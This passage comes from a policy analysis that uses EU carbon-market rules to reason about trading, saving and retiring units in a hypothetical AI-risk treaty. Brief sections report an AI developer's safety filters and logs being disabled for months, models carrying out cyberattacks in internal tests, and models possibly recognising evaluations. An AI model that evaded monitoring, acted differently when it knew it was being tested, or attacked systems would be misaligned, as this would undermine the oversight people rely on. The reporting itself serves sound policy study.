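$$X = \frac{R}{1-u}.$$

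Negotiators who wanted a risk of 0.026% a year and expected 74% of units to go unused would therefore issue units worth 0.1%, which is the cap in the example. If a later rule moved the unused units to A and B, realised risk would rise to 0.095%, or 3.7 times what the negotiators intended. Letting the units lapse, or retiring them, would keep the risk at the intended 0.026%.

The treaty's text would be important evidence of whether governments expected D's units to stay idle. If it allowed sales from the start, they could hardly claim that they did. It is hard to argue that Kyoto's negotiators expected surplus units to go unused, because although they could see in 1997 that emissions in the former Soviet Union had collapsed, they also wrote trading and unlimited carry-over into the protocol. A treaty that banned transfers would give much stronger support to the claim that governments never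 meant all the units to be used.

Relying on idle shares would be a poor way to set a cap in any case. If D developed an AI industry and only half the units stayed idle, realised risk would be 0.05%, almost double the target, even if no country transferred any units. Negotiators would do better to issue only as much risk as they could accept if every unit were used. If A and B refused a cap that low, the treaty could at least record the lower target and require a new vote before anyone reallocated units.

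### How to tell which case applies

The simplest evidence of hot air would be what each state did before the treaty. If D had never hosted a dangerous system, its 60 idle units would not be a sacrifice. Kyoto's negotiators could make this comparison because countries reported their emissions every year and UN experts reviewed the figures. AI has no similar reporting or review, so governments would have to start counting risky projects before they agreed on shares. They would also need a base period that was already over, as in the Doha deal, or states would have a reason to run extra projects to raise their baseline.

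Restraint would leave different traces, such as licence applications a government refused or training runs developers cancelled because of the rules. Governments could fake some of these. An abandoned plan is better evidence if the company had already bought the chips and signed an electricity contract.

To predict whether retirement would lower total use, the secretariat needs to know what A and B would do with more units. Developers could inflate their requests, so a small auction would be a better guide than asking them, provided that sellers had to offer their units and buyers had to pay in advance. If units went unsold even at very low prices, retiring a few would change nothing for the moment. If developers bid billions, D could be fairly sure that each unit it retired would stop a project, even though D never wanted the unit for itself.

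## Does retiring a share lower the total? Evidence from the EU carbon market

High bids for D's units would show that developers want them, but deleting those units lowers the risk only if the treaty body doesn't replace them later. Supporters of retirement usually treat deletion as permanent, while sceptics point out that whoever sets the cap can replace the units, either through an automatic rule that adjusts supply or by agreeing a looser cap at the next review. The EU carbon market has had such an automatic rule since 2019, and in 2026 EU legislators argued about whether they had deleted enough allowances.

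### Using less and cancelling under a fixed cap

Suppose a government issues 1,000 allowances and companies need them all. A power station that used 50 a year closes. Its 50 allowances are now for sale, the price falls a little, and a steelworks that was about to cut its emissions finds it cheaper to buy allowances instead. Total emissions are still 1,000. If companies can save allowances, one may keep the 50 and use them five years later, but the total over the years is the same. This is called the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. If the government cancels the 50 allowances when the power station closes, only 950 remain and emissions fall by 50.

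The same thing happens in the four-state example once demand has risen fourfold and states can trade. The states want 380 units but only 100 are available, so they use all 100. If B's government turns down a project that needs 10 units and leaves those units on the market, A buys them and total use stays at 100. If B deletes them instead, total use falls to 90. When the cap binds, a country that restrains its own AI industry does little for the world's safety unless it also retires the units it saves.

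All of this depends on a fixed cap, but the EU's cap now changes with the number of allowances companies have saved.

### How the Market Stability Reserve works

Companies in the EU carbon market entered 2013 with 1,750 million spare allowances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) blames the economic crisis of 2008 and the use of international credits for the surplus. The Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, was the EU's answer. Each spring the Commission publishes the surplus, meaning the allowances that governments have issued and that companies have neither used nor cancelled, leaving out those already in the reserve. That figure determines what the Commission does over the twelve months from September, as set out in the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation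 in 2025* (2026):

| Surplus at the end of the year | Action over the 12 months from the following September |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the surplus from auctions and put it in the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the surplus minus 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Auction 100 million extra allowances from the reserve |

The two intake formulas meet at the upper threshold, where both give about 263 million.

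By itself, a reserve only delays the use of allowances. In 2018 legislators added a rule, in force since 2023, that permanently invalidates any allowances in the reserve above a limit. That limit was originally the number of allowances auctioned in the previous year. Legislators changed it to a fixed 400 million from 2024 to make the size of the reserve predictable, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026).

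In 2025 the rule worked like this:

1. The reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January.
2. The surplus at the end of 2023 had been about 1,112 million. The Commission was therefore withholding 24% of that, or 266.8 million, between September 2024 and August 2025. Eight of those twelve months fell in 2025 and added 177.9 million.
3. The surplus at the end of 2024 was 1,148 million, so the Commission began withholding 275.5 million in September 2025. The last four months of the year added 91.8 million.
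4. By the end of December the reserve held 669.7 million.
5. On 1 January 2026 the 269.7 million above the limit became invalid, and the reserve was back to 400 million.

The surplus at the end of 2025 was 1,023.5 million allowances. Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported that the surplus had dropped below a key threshold for the first time. The Commission is to withhold the amount above 833 million, which is 190.5 million allowances, between September 2026 and August 2027.

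The legal cap is still a ceiling, but the more allowances companies save, the further below it the real total ends up.

### Why a cut today can lower emissions and a promised cut can raise them

*New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino 2018) explains how invalidation affects the waterbed effect. Suppose companies burn less coal this year and end it with 1 million more spare allowances. If the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, the Commission withholds an extra 1 million allowances. If the reserve is already full, those allowances become invalid, and emissions fall by 1 million tonnes in the long run without anyone requesting a cancellation.

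The process is slower when the surplus is above 1,096 million allowances. The Commission withholds 24% of the extra allowances in the first year, 24% of what remains in the second, and so on. If companies keep the rest in their accounts and the surplus stays above that threshold, the Commission will have withheld 42% of the extra allowances after two years and 75% after five.

This is temporary, as Perino's title indicates. When the surplus falls below 833 million, the Commission stops withholding allowances, and a spare one stays on the market until somebody uses it. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft reports in *Potential impacts of lowering the ETS LRF* (2026) that most models project this will happen around 2030. Closing a coal plant in 2026 could therefore lower total emissions, while closing it in 2033 might only move them elsewhere.

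A future cut can even raise total emissions if companies expect it. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) explain why in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox*. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government announces that it will close coal plants in 2035, which will free 50 million allowances. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper then, so they save fewer and use an extra 10 million now. This shrinks the surplus while the reserve is still taking in allowances, so 10 million fewer become invalid. By 2035 the reserve has stopped taking in allowances, and other companies use the 50 million. Total emissions end up 10 million tonnes higher than they would have been without the planned closures. The size of the effect depends on how strongly companies react to expected prices, but the direction follows from the rules.

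### How a voluntary cancellation can undo itself

The Commission subtracts voluntarily cancelled allowances when it calculates the surplus. Cancelling an allowance therefore reduces the calculated surplus just as if a company had used it, and the Commission may withhold fewer allowances in response.

Suppose a charity buys 10 million allowances from companies that were saving them, and cancels them before the end of the year. The effect depends on the surplus at the time:

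| Surplus before the cancellation (million) | Intake without it | Intake with it | Fall in intake | Net reduction after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 288.0 | 285.6 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 167.0 | 157.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The table assumes that the reserve is full, so any allowances the Commission adds to it become invalid. In the first row, the offset continues in later years. If the surplus stayed above 1,096 million for five years, only about 2.5 million of the charity's 10 million allowances would still lower the total. In the second row, the charity does not lower the total at all, because the Commission auctions 10 million more allowances than it otherwise would have.

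The reserve has probably offset Germany's cancellation of 514,000 allowances in 2025. If Germany had auctioned them and companies had kept them, the year-end surplus would have been 514,000 higher but still within the middle band, and the Commission would now be withholding 514,000 more allowances. German officials' adjustment for the reserve covers only the plant closures, so the cancellation itself still lowers the surplus.

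The Commission counts only 739,044 allowances voluntarily cancelled between 2013 and 2025, compared with 19.6 billion tonnes of emissions. If a large state also cancelled allowances, however, the same rule could return hundreds of millions of them.

A charity could get around the problem by waiting to cancel its allowances. An allowance in its account still counts towards the surplus, even if the charity never intends to use it. The charity can buy allowances now, hold them while the reserve is taking others in, and cancel them once the surplus has fallen below 833 million. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2019) proposed this in *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program*. But donors have to trust the charity not to sell its allowances in the meantime.

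The EU could also change the formula so that voluntarily cancelled allowances still count as being in circulation. It already does this for allowances that certain member states cancel to help meet their targets for sectors such as transport and farming, which came to 37 million between 2021 and 2025, and for allowances cancelled under a separate rule for shipping. With this change, the charity's 10 million would not reduce the intake, and total supply would fall by the full 10 million.

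### The 2026 dispute over invalidation

The EU had invalidated 3.2 billion allowances by the end of 2024, and CE Delft puts the total by mid-2026 at around 3.4 billion. That is about three years of the emissions the market now covers, and more than 6,000 times the number Germany has cancelled.

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances. It argued that invalidation had removed the old surplus as intended, and that the cap was now falling so fast that allowances could become scarce from the mid-2030s. Keeping more allowances in the reserve would let the EU release more if that happened. The Commission warned that further invalidation would raise prices both immediately and during such a shortage. It relied on work for a wider review due in July rather than carrying out a separate impact assessment.

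Politics also mattered. In March, ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, had called the carbon market an "existential risk" for key industries (Dwyer 2026, *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*). EU leaders were also worried about energy prices that month.

CE Delft, working for the Dutch environmental group Natuur & Milieu, estimated that ending invalidation would add about 400 million tonnes of CO2, with a range of 200 to 600 million. Without invalidation, the reserve would grow to about 800 million allowances instead of 400 million. The EU would then release 100 million a year from 2035 to 2042, whereas under the old rule releases would stop in 2038. Ending invalidation a year later, in January 2028, would reduce the extra emissions to about 240 million tonnes because the reserve takes in so many allowances in 2027.

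The estimate depends on CE Delft's assumption that the EU would go on auctioning the reserve after the cap falls to zero in 2039. Existing law sets the cap's path but does not specify what happens to the reserve after that, and on CE Delft's timetable the additional 400 million allowances reach the market only from 2039 onwards. The think tank Sandbag reached a similar result with its own model in its *EU ETS review* (2026). It found that ending invalidation would add between 291 and 440 million allowances by 2040, depending on how fast emissions fall, although it combined the change with a looser cap.

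CE Delft takes the case for a buffer seriously, although its client campaigns for the environment. The reserve's rules are based on the assumption that a large surplus means governments have issued too many allowances. But companies also save allowances because they expect scarcity, as the American utilities did. The more they save, the more allowances become invalid, which makes future allowances scarcer and gives companies a reason to save even more. Once the reserve is empty, the EU has no allowances left to release and prices could jump. CE Delft cites modelling by Sørhus and colleagues in which prices in 2039 and 2040 were 15% to 25% higher with a reserve limited to 400 million allowances than with one of 533 million.

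CE Delft objected to the Commission's plan because many allowances would still be in the reserve when the cap reached zero in 2039, almost as many as would be in circulation. Releasing them could create a glut and push prices down after 2040. CE Delft recommended keeping invalidation with a somewhat higher limit. It thought a limit of about 480 million would be enough if releases were also tied to the size of the surplus.

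Legislators chose a much higher number. In September, Parliament's environment committee voted to keep invalidation but raise the limit to 650 million from March 2027, according to MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026). Member states agreed their own position on 23 September, as the Council of the EU's *Marktstabilitätsreserve* (2026) announced. On 20 October, negotiators for both sides settled on 700 million, to apply as soon as the change became law. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that they also agreed to consider lowering the limit gradually as part of the wider review.

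Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* shows that four groups, from the centre-right EPP to the Greens, cast 366 of the votes in favour. The Council still had to adopt the text formally, but its representative had promised in a letter of 28 October to accept Parliament's position. The decision takes effect on the third day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, and until then the limit is 400 million.

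The date matters because the next invalidation is due on 1 January 2027. On the Commission's figures, the reserve should contain about 647 million allowances at the end of 2026. If the old limit still applied the next day, about 247 million of them would become invalid, equal to roughly a fifth of the market's annual emissions, whereas none would under the new limit.

By CE Delft's estimate, the compromise would keep most of the allowances that the old limit would have deleted. If the reserve would otherwise have grown to 800 million allowances, a limit of 700 million deletes only 100 million, compared with 400 million under the old limit of 400 million. If the EU eventually releases the extra 300 million, emissions would be up to 300 million tonnes higher than under the old rule.

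A higher limit also changes what a voluntary cancellation achieves. While the reserve is below 700 million, a smaller intake leaves fewer allowances for the EU to release in the 2030s. The cancellation therefore does lower the total, but only after many years. Once the reserve is over the limit, the cancellation is offset again. If the new rule takes effect before January, the reserve will probably pass 700 million in spring 2027.

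### A looser cap after the deletions

In July the European Commission proposed a larger change, described in its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Under existing law, the cap shrinks each year from 2028 by 4.4% of a fixed baseline. The proposal would slow this to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, so that the EU would still issue allowances in the 2040s. The reserve would also take in 12% of a large surplus instead of 24%.

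Sandbag estimates that the slower decline alone would add 1,099 million allowances by 2040, about a third of the number invalidated so far. Critics quoted by Dwyer estimate that the plans would add between 1.4 and 2 billion tonnes of emissions. The Commission replies that the old path would have gone further than EU climate law requires, and that the new one still fits the target of cutting emissions to 90% below 1990 levels by 2040.

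None of the proposals would revive an invalidated allowance, and the Commission defends the slower decline by citing the 2040 target and the needs of industry. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the EU is simply handing back what it deleted. Legislators might have wanted a looser cap even if invalidation had never existed. The April proposal is better evidence for the sceptics, because in it the Commission used past deletions as a reason to delete less in future. Both proposals also came while industry was complaining about costs, which deletions raise by making allowances scarcer.

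### What a treaty body could do after a retirement

A treaty on AI risk could automatically undo D's retirement in the same way if its secretariat copied the EU's formula. Suppose the secretariat cut next year's cap by one unit for every unused unit that states still held. If D deleted 20 of its unused units before the count, the secretariat would cut the cap by 20 fewer units.

Members could also offset the retirement in negotiations. Suppose they had planned to lower the cap from 100 units to 80 at the next review, and D retires 20 units first. A and B argue that supply has already fallen to 80, and the members drop the planned cut. Total supply is 80 either way, but D now bears the whole reduction. A proportional cut would have taken 12 units from D, 3.8 from C, 3.4 from B and 0.8 from A.

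Replacing retired units outright would be harder under population shares than in the EU. If D retired its 60 units and the members then issued 60 new ones by the usual formula, D would receive 36 of them and could retire those too. A and B would get only 12.6 between them. To recover more, A and B would have to demand a much higher cap or a different formula, and either would be hard to present as a routine adjustment.

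Even a small expected offset could stop states from retiring units. If the treaty body gives back a fraction $g$ of what states retire, a retirement of $R$ units lowers the total by only $(1-g)R$. In the earlier pledge between C and D, D gained $62.1 billion in avoided harm and gave up at most $60 billion in sales. D would still come out ahead only if

$$62.1\,(1-g) > 60,$$

which means $g$ has to be below about 3.4%. If D expected the members to give back even one unit in twenty, it would do better to sell.

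### Rules that would make a retirement last

The automatic offset is easy to prevent. When a formula depends on the surplus, the secretariat should count voluntarily retired units as if they were still in circulation, as the EU already does for some cancellations. D's deletion would then not change the result.

Preventing a negotiated offset is harder. The treaty could fix the caps for several periods before any state may retire units, then subtract retired units from each of those caps. If the caps were 100, 90 and 80, and D permanently retired 20, the members could use at most 80, 70 and 60. They could not present D's 20 as part of the planned decline, because the schedule would record the decline they had agreed to before D retired anything.

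But members can rewrite a schedule. In 2023 the EU set a carbon market cap that would fall to zero in 2039, and in 2026 the Commission proposed a slower decline. A treaty could make this harder by requiring any increase to win a large majority that includes the states that had retired units. A veto would let D protect its retirement, but D might also block an increase that everyone else had good reason to want. For instance, if better safeguards halved the danger of each project, the members could allow twice as many projects at the same total risk.

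A narrower rule would separate the two cases. An independent panel could review how much risk each type of project carries, and the secretariat could lower the number of units a project needs when the evidence supported it. The total number of units would stay the same, so safer technology would allow more projects without anyone reissuing D's units. But A and B would then put pressure on the panel, and if it overestimated how safe their projects are, the effect would be the same as loosening the cap.

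Evidence from the EU can only partly show whether members would keep to such rules. A fair test would compare the caps that legislators chose after large deletions with the caps they would have chosen otherwise. That comparison is difficult because there is only one carbon market of this kind, and high energy prices were also pushing its legislators in the same direction in 2026. A treaty with published schedules would leave a clearer record, especially if some periods followed large retirements and others did not.

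Prices might provide an earlier answer if states could trade units for future years. Suppose D announced a permanent retirement, and the price of this year's units rose but the price of units for years after the next review hardly moved. That would suggest that buyers expected the members to give the retired units back. The EU's experience shows that such price changes are hard to interpret. Allowance prices fell by 3.9% after the Commission announced in April 2026 that it planned to end invalidation, then quickly recovered. Traders may have doubted that the plan would pass, or they may have cared little about allowances that would not reach the market until the late 2030s.

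## Does AI risk add up across years as emissions do?

Even if nobody ever replaced a retired unit and states eventually used every unit they saved, supporters and opponents of saving would still disagree about whether a unit carries the same risk whenever a state uses it. If it does, D causes no extra risk by keeping this year's 60 units until year six. Saving raises the world's total risk if units are more dangerous when used later, and lowers it if they are safer.

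Carbon markets can mostly ignore the year in which a tonne is emitted. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne from 2031 causes nearly as much long-term warming as a tonne from 2026. Climate negotiators could therefore argue about how many old units Russia might keep without arguing about what each one stood for. An AI treaty would have no similar physical constant to fix what each unit stood for.

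### Adding up the years

Let $R_t$ be the chance of a catastrophe in year $t$, and assume for now that each year's risk is independent of the others. The world gets through the first year with probability $1-R_1$, and through the first two with probability $(1-R_1)(1-R_2)$. The chance of at least one catastrophe in $T$ years is therefore

$$R_{\text{total}} = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-R_t).$$

For two years, the combined risk is $R_1+R_2-R_1R_2$. The last term removes the double counting of cases in which both years would have gone wrong. At 0.1% a year, that term is one in a million, so simple addition is close enough. Addition becomes less accurate as the risks grow or the period lengthens. Adding a risk of 0.1% a year over a century gives 10%, when the true figure is 9.5%. Adding a risk of 10% a year over a decade gives 100%, when the true figure is 65%.

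Over six years, the four-state example gives these totals if nobody's plans change until year six:

| Rule | Units used in each of years 1–5 | Units used in year 6 | Total units | Six-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse without transfers, or C and D retire all 74 | 26 | 26 | 156 | 0.16% |
| Reallocation | 95 | 95 | 570 | 0.57% |
| Saving, then full use | 26 | 470 | 600 | 0.60% |

Saving is slightly worse than reallocation only because states eventually use all 600 units, whereas under reallocation 5 expire every year. If D never used or sold its savings, the total under saving would be much closer to the total under lapse.

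### What bunching and delay change

Concentrating use in one year, even 470 units, adds almost nothing by itself to the total risk. The total is 0.5993% when states save units, and would have been 0.5985% if they had used 100 units in each of the six years. Even this small gap arises only because the calculation adds up the units within each year. If the risk is compounded unit by unit, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is $(1-r)^{600}$ regardless of when states use the units.

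Delay still has some value, because people still live the years before a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone at the start of the year it happened. With 100 units a year, the average person would lose about 7.7 days of the six years. With saving, most of the risk comes in the last year, and the expected loss is about 3.6 days. The difference is about 89 million years of life across 8 billion people. A government that cares mainly about whether humanity survives at all would see little benefit, since the chance of reaching year seven is the same.

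### Risks that share a cause

The risks from different AI projects are probably not independent. Developers copy each other's methods, so one hidden flaw could be present in projects across many countries and years.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the industry's usual safety method has such a flaw. With the flaw, each unit carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and without it, none. The average is still 0.001% per unit, so the treaty's accounts are correct for any single unit. But the total risk for 600 units falls from 0.60% to 0.45%, because later units partly repeat a risk the world has already taken. The 156 units used under lapse carry a total risk of 0.14%. Using all 600 units therefore adds about 0.31 percentage points of risk instead of 0.44, which makes reallocation and saving look a little better.

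Five years and 130 units without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the flaw exists only from 1% to 0.88%. Near misses would be much more informative, but bunching leaves less time to learn from them. If a project in year one caused a small accident, developers might trace the fault and fix it before year two. But if states used 470 units in a single year, many of the projects would be under way before anyone understood the accident.

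One fault can affect many uses at once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a failure at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that stop models from helping to make biological weapons, on every exchange through the company's human feedback platforms. It also switched off the logs, so nobody reviewing them would have noticed. About 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic later searched the exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. A treaty that treated those 133 million exchanges as independent risks would not have accounted for the main danger, the setting they shared.

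### Dangers that begin above a threshold

Some dangers may appear only when a model becomes capable enough. Using 200 units in a single project could then be disastrous, even if 600 units spread over many small projects would be harmless. If states cannot save allowances, no project finished within one year can use more than 100 units, even if one state buys the entire cap. After five years of saving, a project could use up to 470. Bunching barely matters when risks are independent and proportional to use, but here it could determine whether anyone crosses the capability threshold.

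Spreading units out would not guarantee safety either, because developers build on earlier models and could cross the threshold in several smaller steps. But it would give inspectors more chances to stop them before they crossed it.

If units measured risk, the secretariat would require far more of them for a project above the threshold than for one below it, and saving units would create no special problem. But the secretariat would have to know where the threshold was. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requiring approval for those above $10^{22}$. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced development, and they concede that they set the limits low because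 nobody knows what scale of training would be particularly dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Whether safeguards keep up

Safety research could make a project in year six less dangerous than the same project today. If the treaty measures risk correctly, the project will need fewer units, and each unit will still represent a 0.001% risk. If the treaty instead counts compute, or charges a fixed number of units for each type of project, the risk per unit will change over time, falling as safeguards improve and probably rising as models become more capable.

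The table compares two ways of using the same 600 units. The 20% annual trend is invented, and the danger of a unit in year one is always 0.001%.

| Danger of one unit | 100 units every year | 26 a year, then 470 in year six |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Falls by 20% a year | 0.37% | 0.24% |
| Rises by 20% a year | 0.99% | 1.36% |

Saving cuts the total by about a third if units become safer, and increases it by more than a third if they become more dangerous. The economists' exchange rate between years could correct for either trend only if someone had measured it.

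### How better algorithms inflate saved compute

Every published proposal for AI permits counts hardware or computation. One fairly clear part of the trend for those units is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, explains the usual measure, effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given level of capability, the same number of operations provides twice as much effective compute as before.

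These gains compound. If efficiency triples every year, a unit that D saves for three years buys $3^3 = 27$ times as much effective compute as it would have bought at the start. The true rate is very uncertain:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models improves by about 3 times a year. Its calculation compares prices for a fixed level of performance, looks only at open models to limit the effect of competition, and removes the fall in hardware prices.
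- For training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study.
- Ho's best guess for training is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and relies on subjective weights for the different levels.

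| Annual gain in efficiency | Effective compute from a unit saved for three years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times as much |
| 3 times | 27 |
| 10 times | 1,000 |
| 60 times | 216,000 |

Ho distrusts the exact numbers, including those in a paper Ho co-wrote, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use and tests soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress over many years. Much of the gain may also come from better data rather than better algorithms. D could benefit from both without using any units, since it could wait for other countries' discoveries and then train on the output of their stronger models. Ho cites an early case in which a copy of the language model BERT kept 97% of the original's abilities and used only 3% of its training compute.

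A second complication makes bunching look worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run, and that one change of model design accounts for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale. Ho reports that, in the same comparison, the newer design needed about 6 times less compute in very small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern holds for the largest models, using 300 saved units in one big run would gain far more than spreading them across small ones. However, the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training, so applying their results at that scale is a large extrapolation.

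Units used in the year they are issued have the same problem. If the effective compute that a unit allows triples every year, each of the 100 units the treaty issues in year four allows 27 times as much as a unit did in year one, so a fixed compute cap loosens every year. Saving makes this worse by moving use from years when a unit allows little to years when it allows a lot. Using 100 units a year for six years would give the world as much effective compute as 36,400 units at the year-one rate. Using 26 a year for five years and 470 in the sixth would give about 117,000, more than three times as much from the same 600 units.

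Governments could shrink the cap as algorithms improved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that legislators plan to update AI thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure they are based on. But a smaller cap in year six would not reduce the 300 units D had already saved unless the treaty also applied the change to savings.

More effective compute does not always mean more danger. By year four, 27 times as much effective compute might only let D build a model that A had been running for two years, and the world would have had time to prepare. That time would help more against cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software, than against biological weapons. Ho points out that soon after leading models become able to help novices make such weapons, novices may have enough compute to train similar models themselves.

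### Evidence that progress is speeding up

Assuming a constant annual rate may already be too optimistic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

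If efficiency had been tripling every year and that pace doubled, efficiency would grow ninefold each year ($3^2$), and a unit saved for three years would yield 729 times as much effective compute instead of 27. Even that may be too low, because Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that capability depends on both efficiency and the amount of training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must grow about 2 to 3 times as fast as it did to account for the whole acceleration. At 3 times the old pace, the same unit would yield nearly 20,000 times as much. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

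There are good reasons not to build a treaty on these figures. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. One possible explanation is that tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Still, even the lowest figure in the range is an acceleration, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop it.

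Someone has to estimate the risk itself to tell whether a saved unit becomes more dangerous. Faster progress in capability is not enough evidence, because safeguards might improve just as quickly.

### Risk in words instead of units

The developers' own assessments come closest to such an estimate, but they use words instead of numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The incidents included cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the detailed argument behind the rating, Anthropic grades its claims with phrases such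 as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated".

A secretariat could not convert these ratings into units. Anthropic's use would have risen from 10 units to 100, the entire world's cap, if "very low" meant 0.01% a year and "low" meant 0.1%, but only from 1 unit to 2 if they meant 0.001% and 0.002%. The change from "very low" to "low" does suggest that safeguards at one leading company did not improve faster than the danger grew between February and August. But the rating covers all of the company's activity, which was growing, so the higher rating is weak evidence that each unit of compute had become more dangerous.

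Individual researchers sometimes do give numbers, and these are much larger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one example. A 10% chance is 10,000 units, or a hundred years of the world's cap. The two assessments need not conflict, because the company was rating particular models over a few months and the researcher was presumably thinking about AI over a much longer period. For a treaty, though, it would matter greatly how much of that 10% belonged to each year.

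Outside reviewers have also disputed the ratings. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In August Anthropic maintained that its pace of progress had not doubled, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report also downgraded part of the February verdict, for a period that had already ended, because of the filter failure.

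An error of this kind applies to every unit, so it does not cancel out over many units. If each unit turned out to carry a 0.01% risk instead of 0.001%, the 600 units would carry a combined risk of 5.8%, and the 370 that C and D had saved would account for more than half of it. One advantage of saving is that a treaty body that discovers the error in year six can still change what a saved unit is worth, but it can do nothing about units that states have already used.

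### Measurements that would show the trend

To judge whether saving allowances is safe, governments need to know whether a unit's danger is rising or falling, not the exact probability of a catastrophe, which is harder to measure.

If allowances are measured in compute, testers could train the best model they can each year with the same number of operations and give it the same tests of dangerous ability. Ho describes a similar comparison for general knowledge, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a standard test although both used the same training compute. This implies a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain each year. A treaty body would want the same comparison for cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research.

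It would also need to know how often safeguards fail. Suppose the chance that a model of fixed compute can help with a serious attack rises from 10% to 20% over a year. If the failure rate of safeguards falls from 4% to 1%, the combined chance drops from 0.4% to 0.2%, and a saved unit has become safer. If the failure rate falls only to 3%, the combined chance rises to 0.6%. Testers would have to check both how well the safeguards work and how much of the traffic they cover, since Anthropic's filters failed on its feedback platforms because they never ran there.

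Two measurements would test the other assumptions. Results from models of several sizes would show whether dangerous abilities grow steadily with size or jump. A shared register of accidents would show how often accidents at different companies had the same cause, and so whether it was reasonable to treat the companies' risks as independent.

All of these depend on tests that stay difficult and on models that behave normally during them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's findings, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Access to internal data could be just as hard to secure. METR saw such data at Anthropic only on terms that let the company redact what the public could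 read. If a treaty's secretariat accepted the same terms and then cut the value of D's 300 saved units, it might be unable to show D the evidence for the cut.

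## Rules that combine saving, reallocation and retirement

That dispute would matter much less if D had never been able to build up 300 units. Drafters can combine saving, reallocation and retirement by letting states save some units, sell some and lose the rest. C and D then keep part of their surplus, A and B get some of the units they want, and the treaty can limit how much risk builds up for a single year.

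Under unlimited saving, states could use 470 units in year six. The rules below reduce that figure or the number of units in use each year. The year-six figures assume that C and D leave 74 units unused in each of the first five years and sell none of them, except where the text introduces sales.

### A limit on carry-over

The simplest rule lets each state carry forward up to a fixed percentage of its annual share. For example, under EU fisheries rules dating from the 1990s, a country that has not caught its full quota of certain stocks can move up to 10% of it to the following year.

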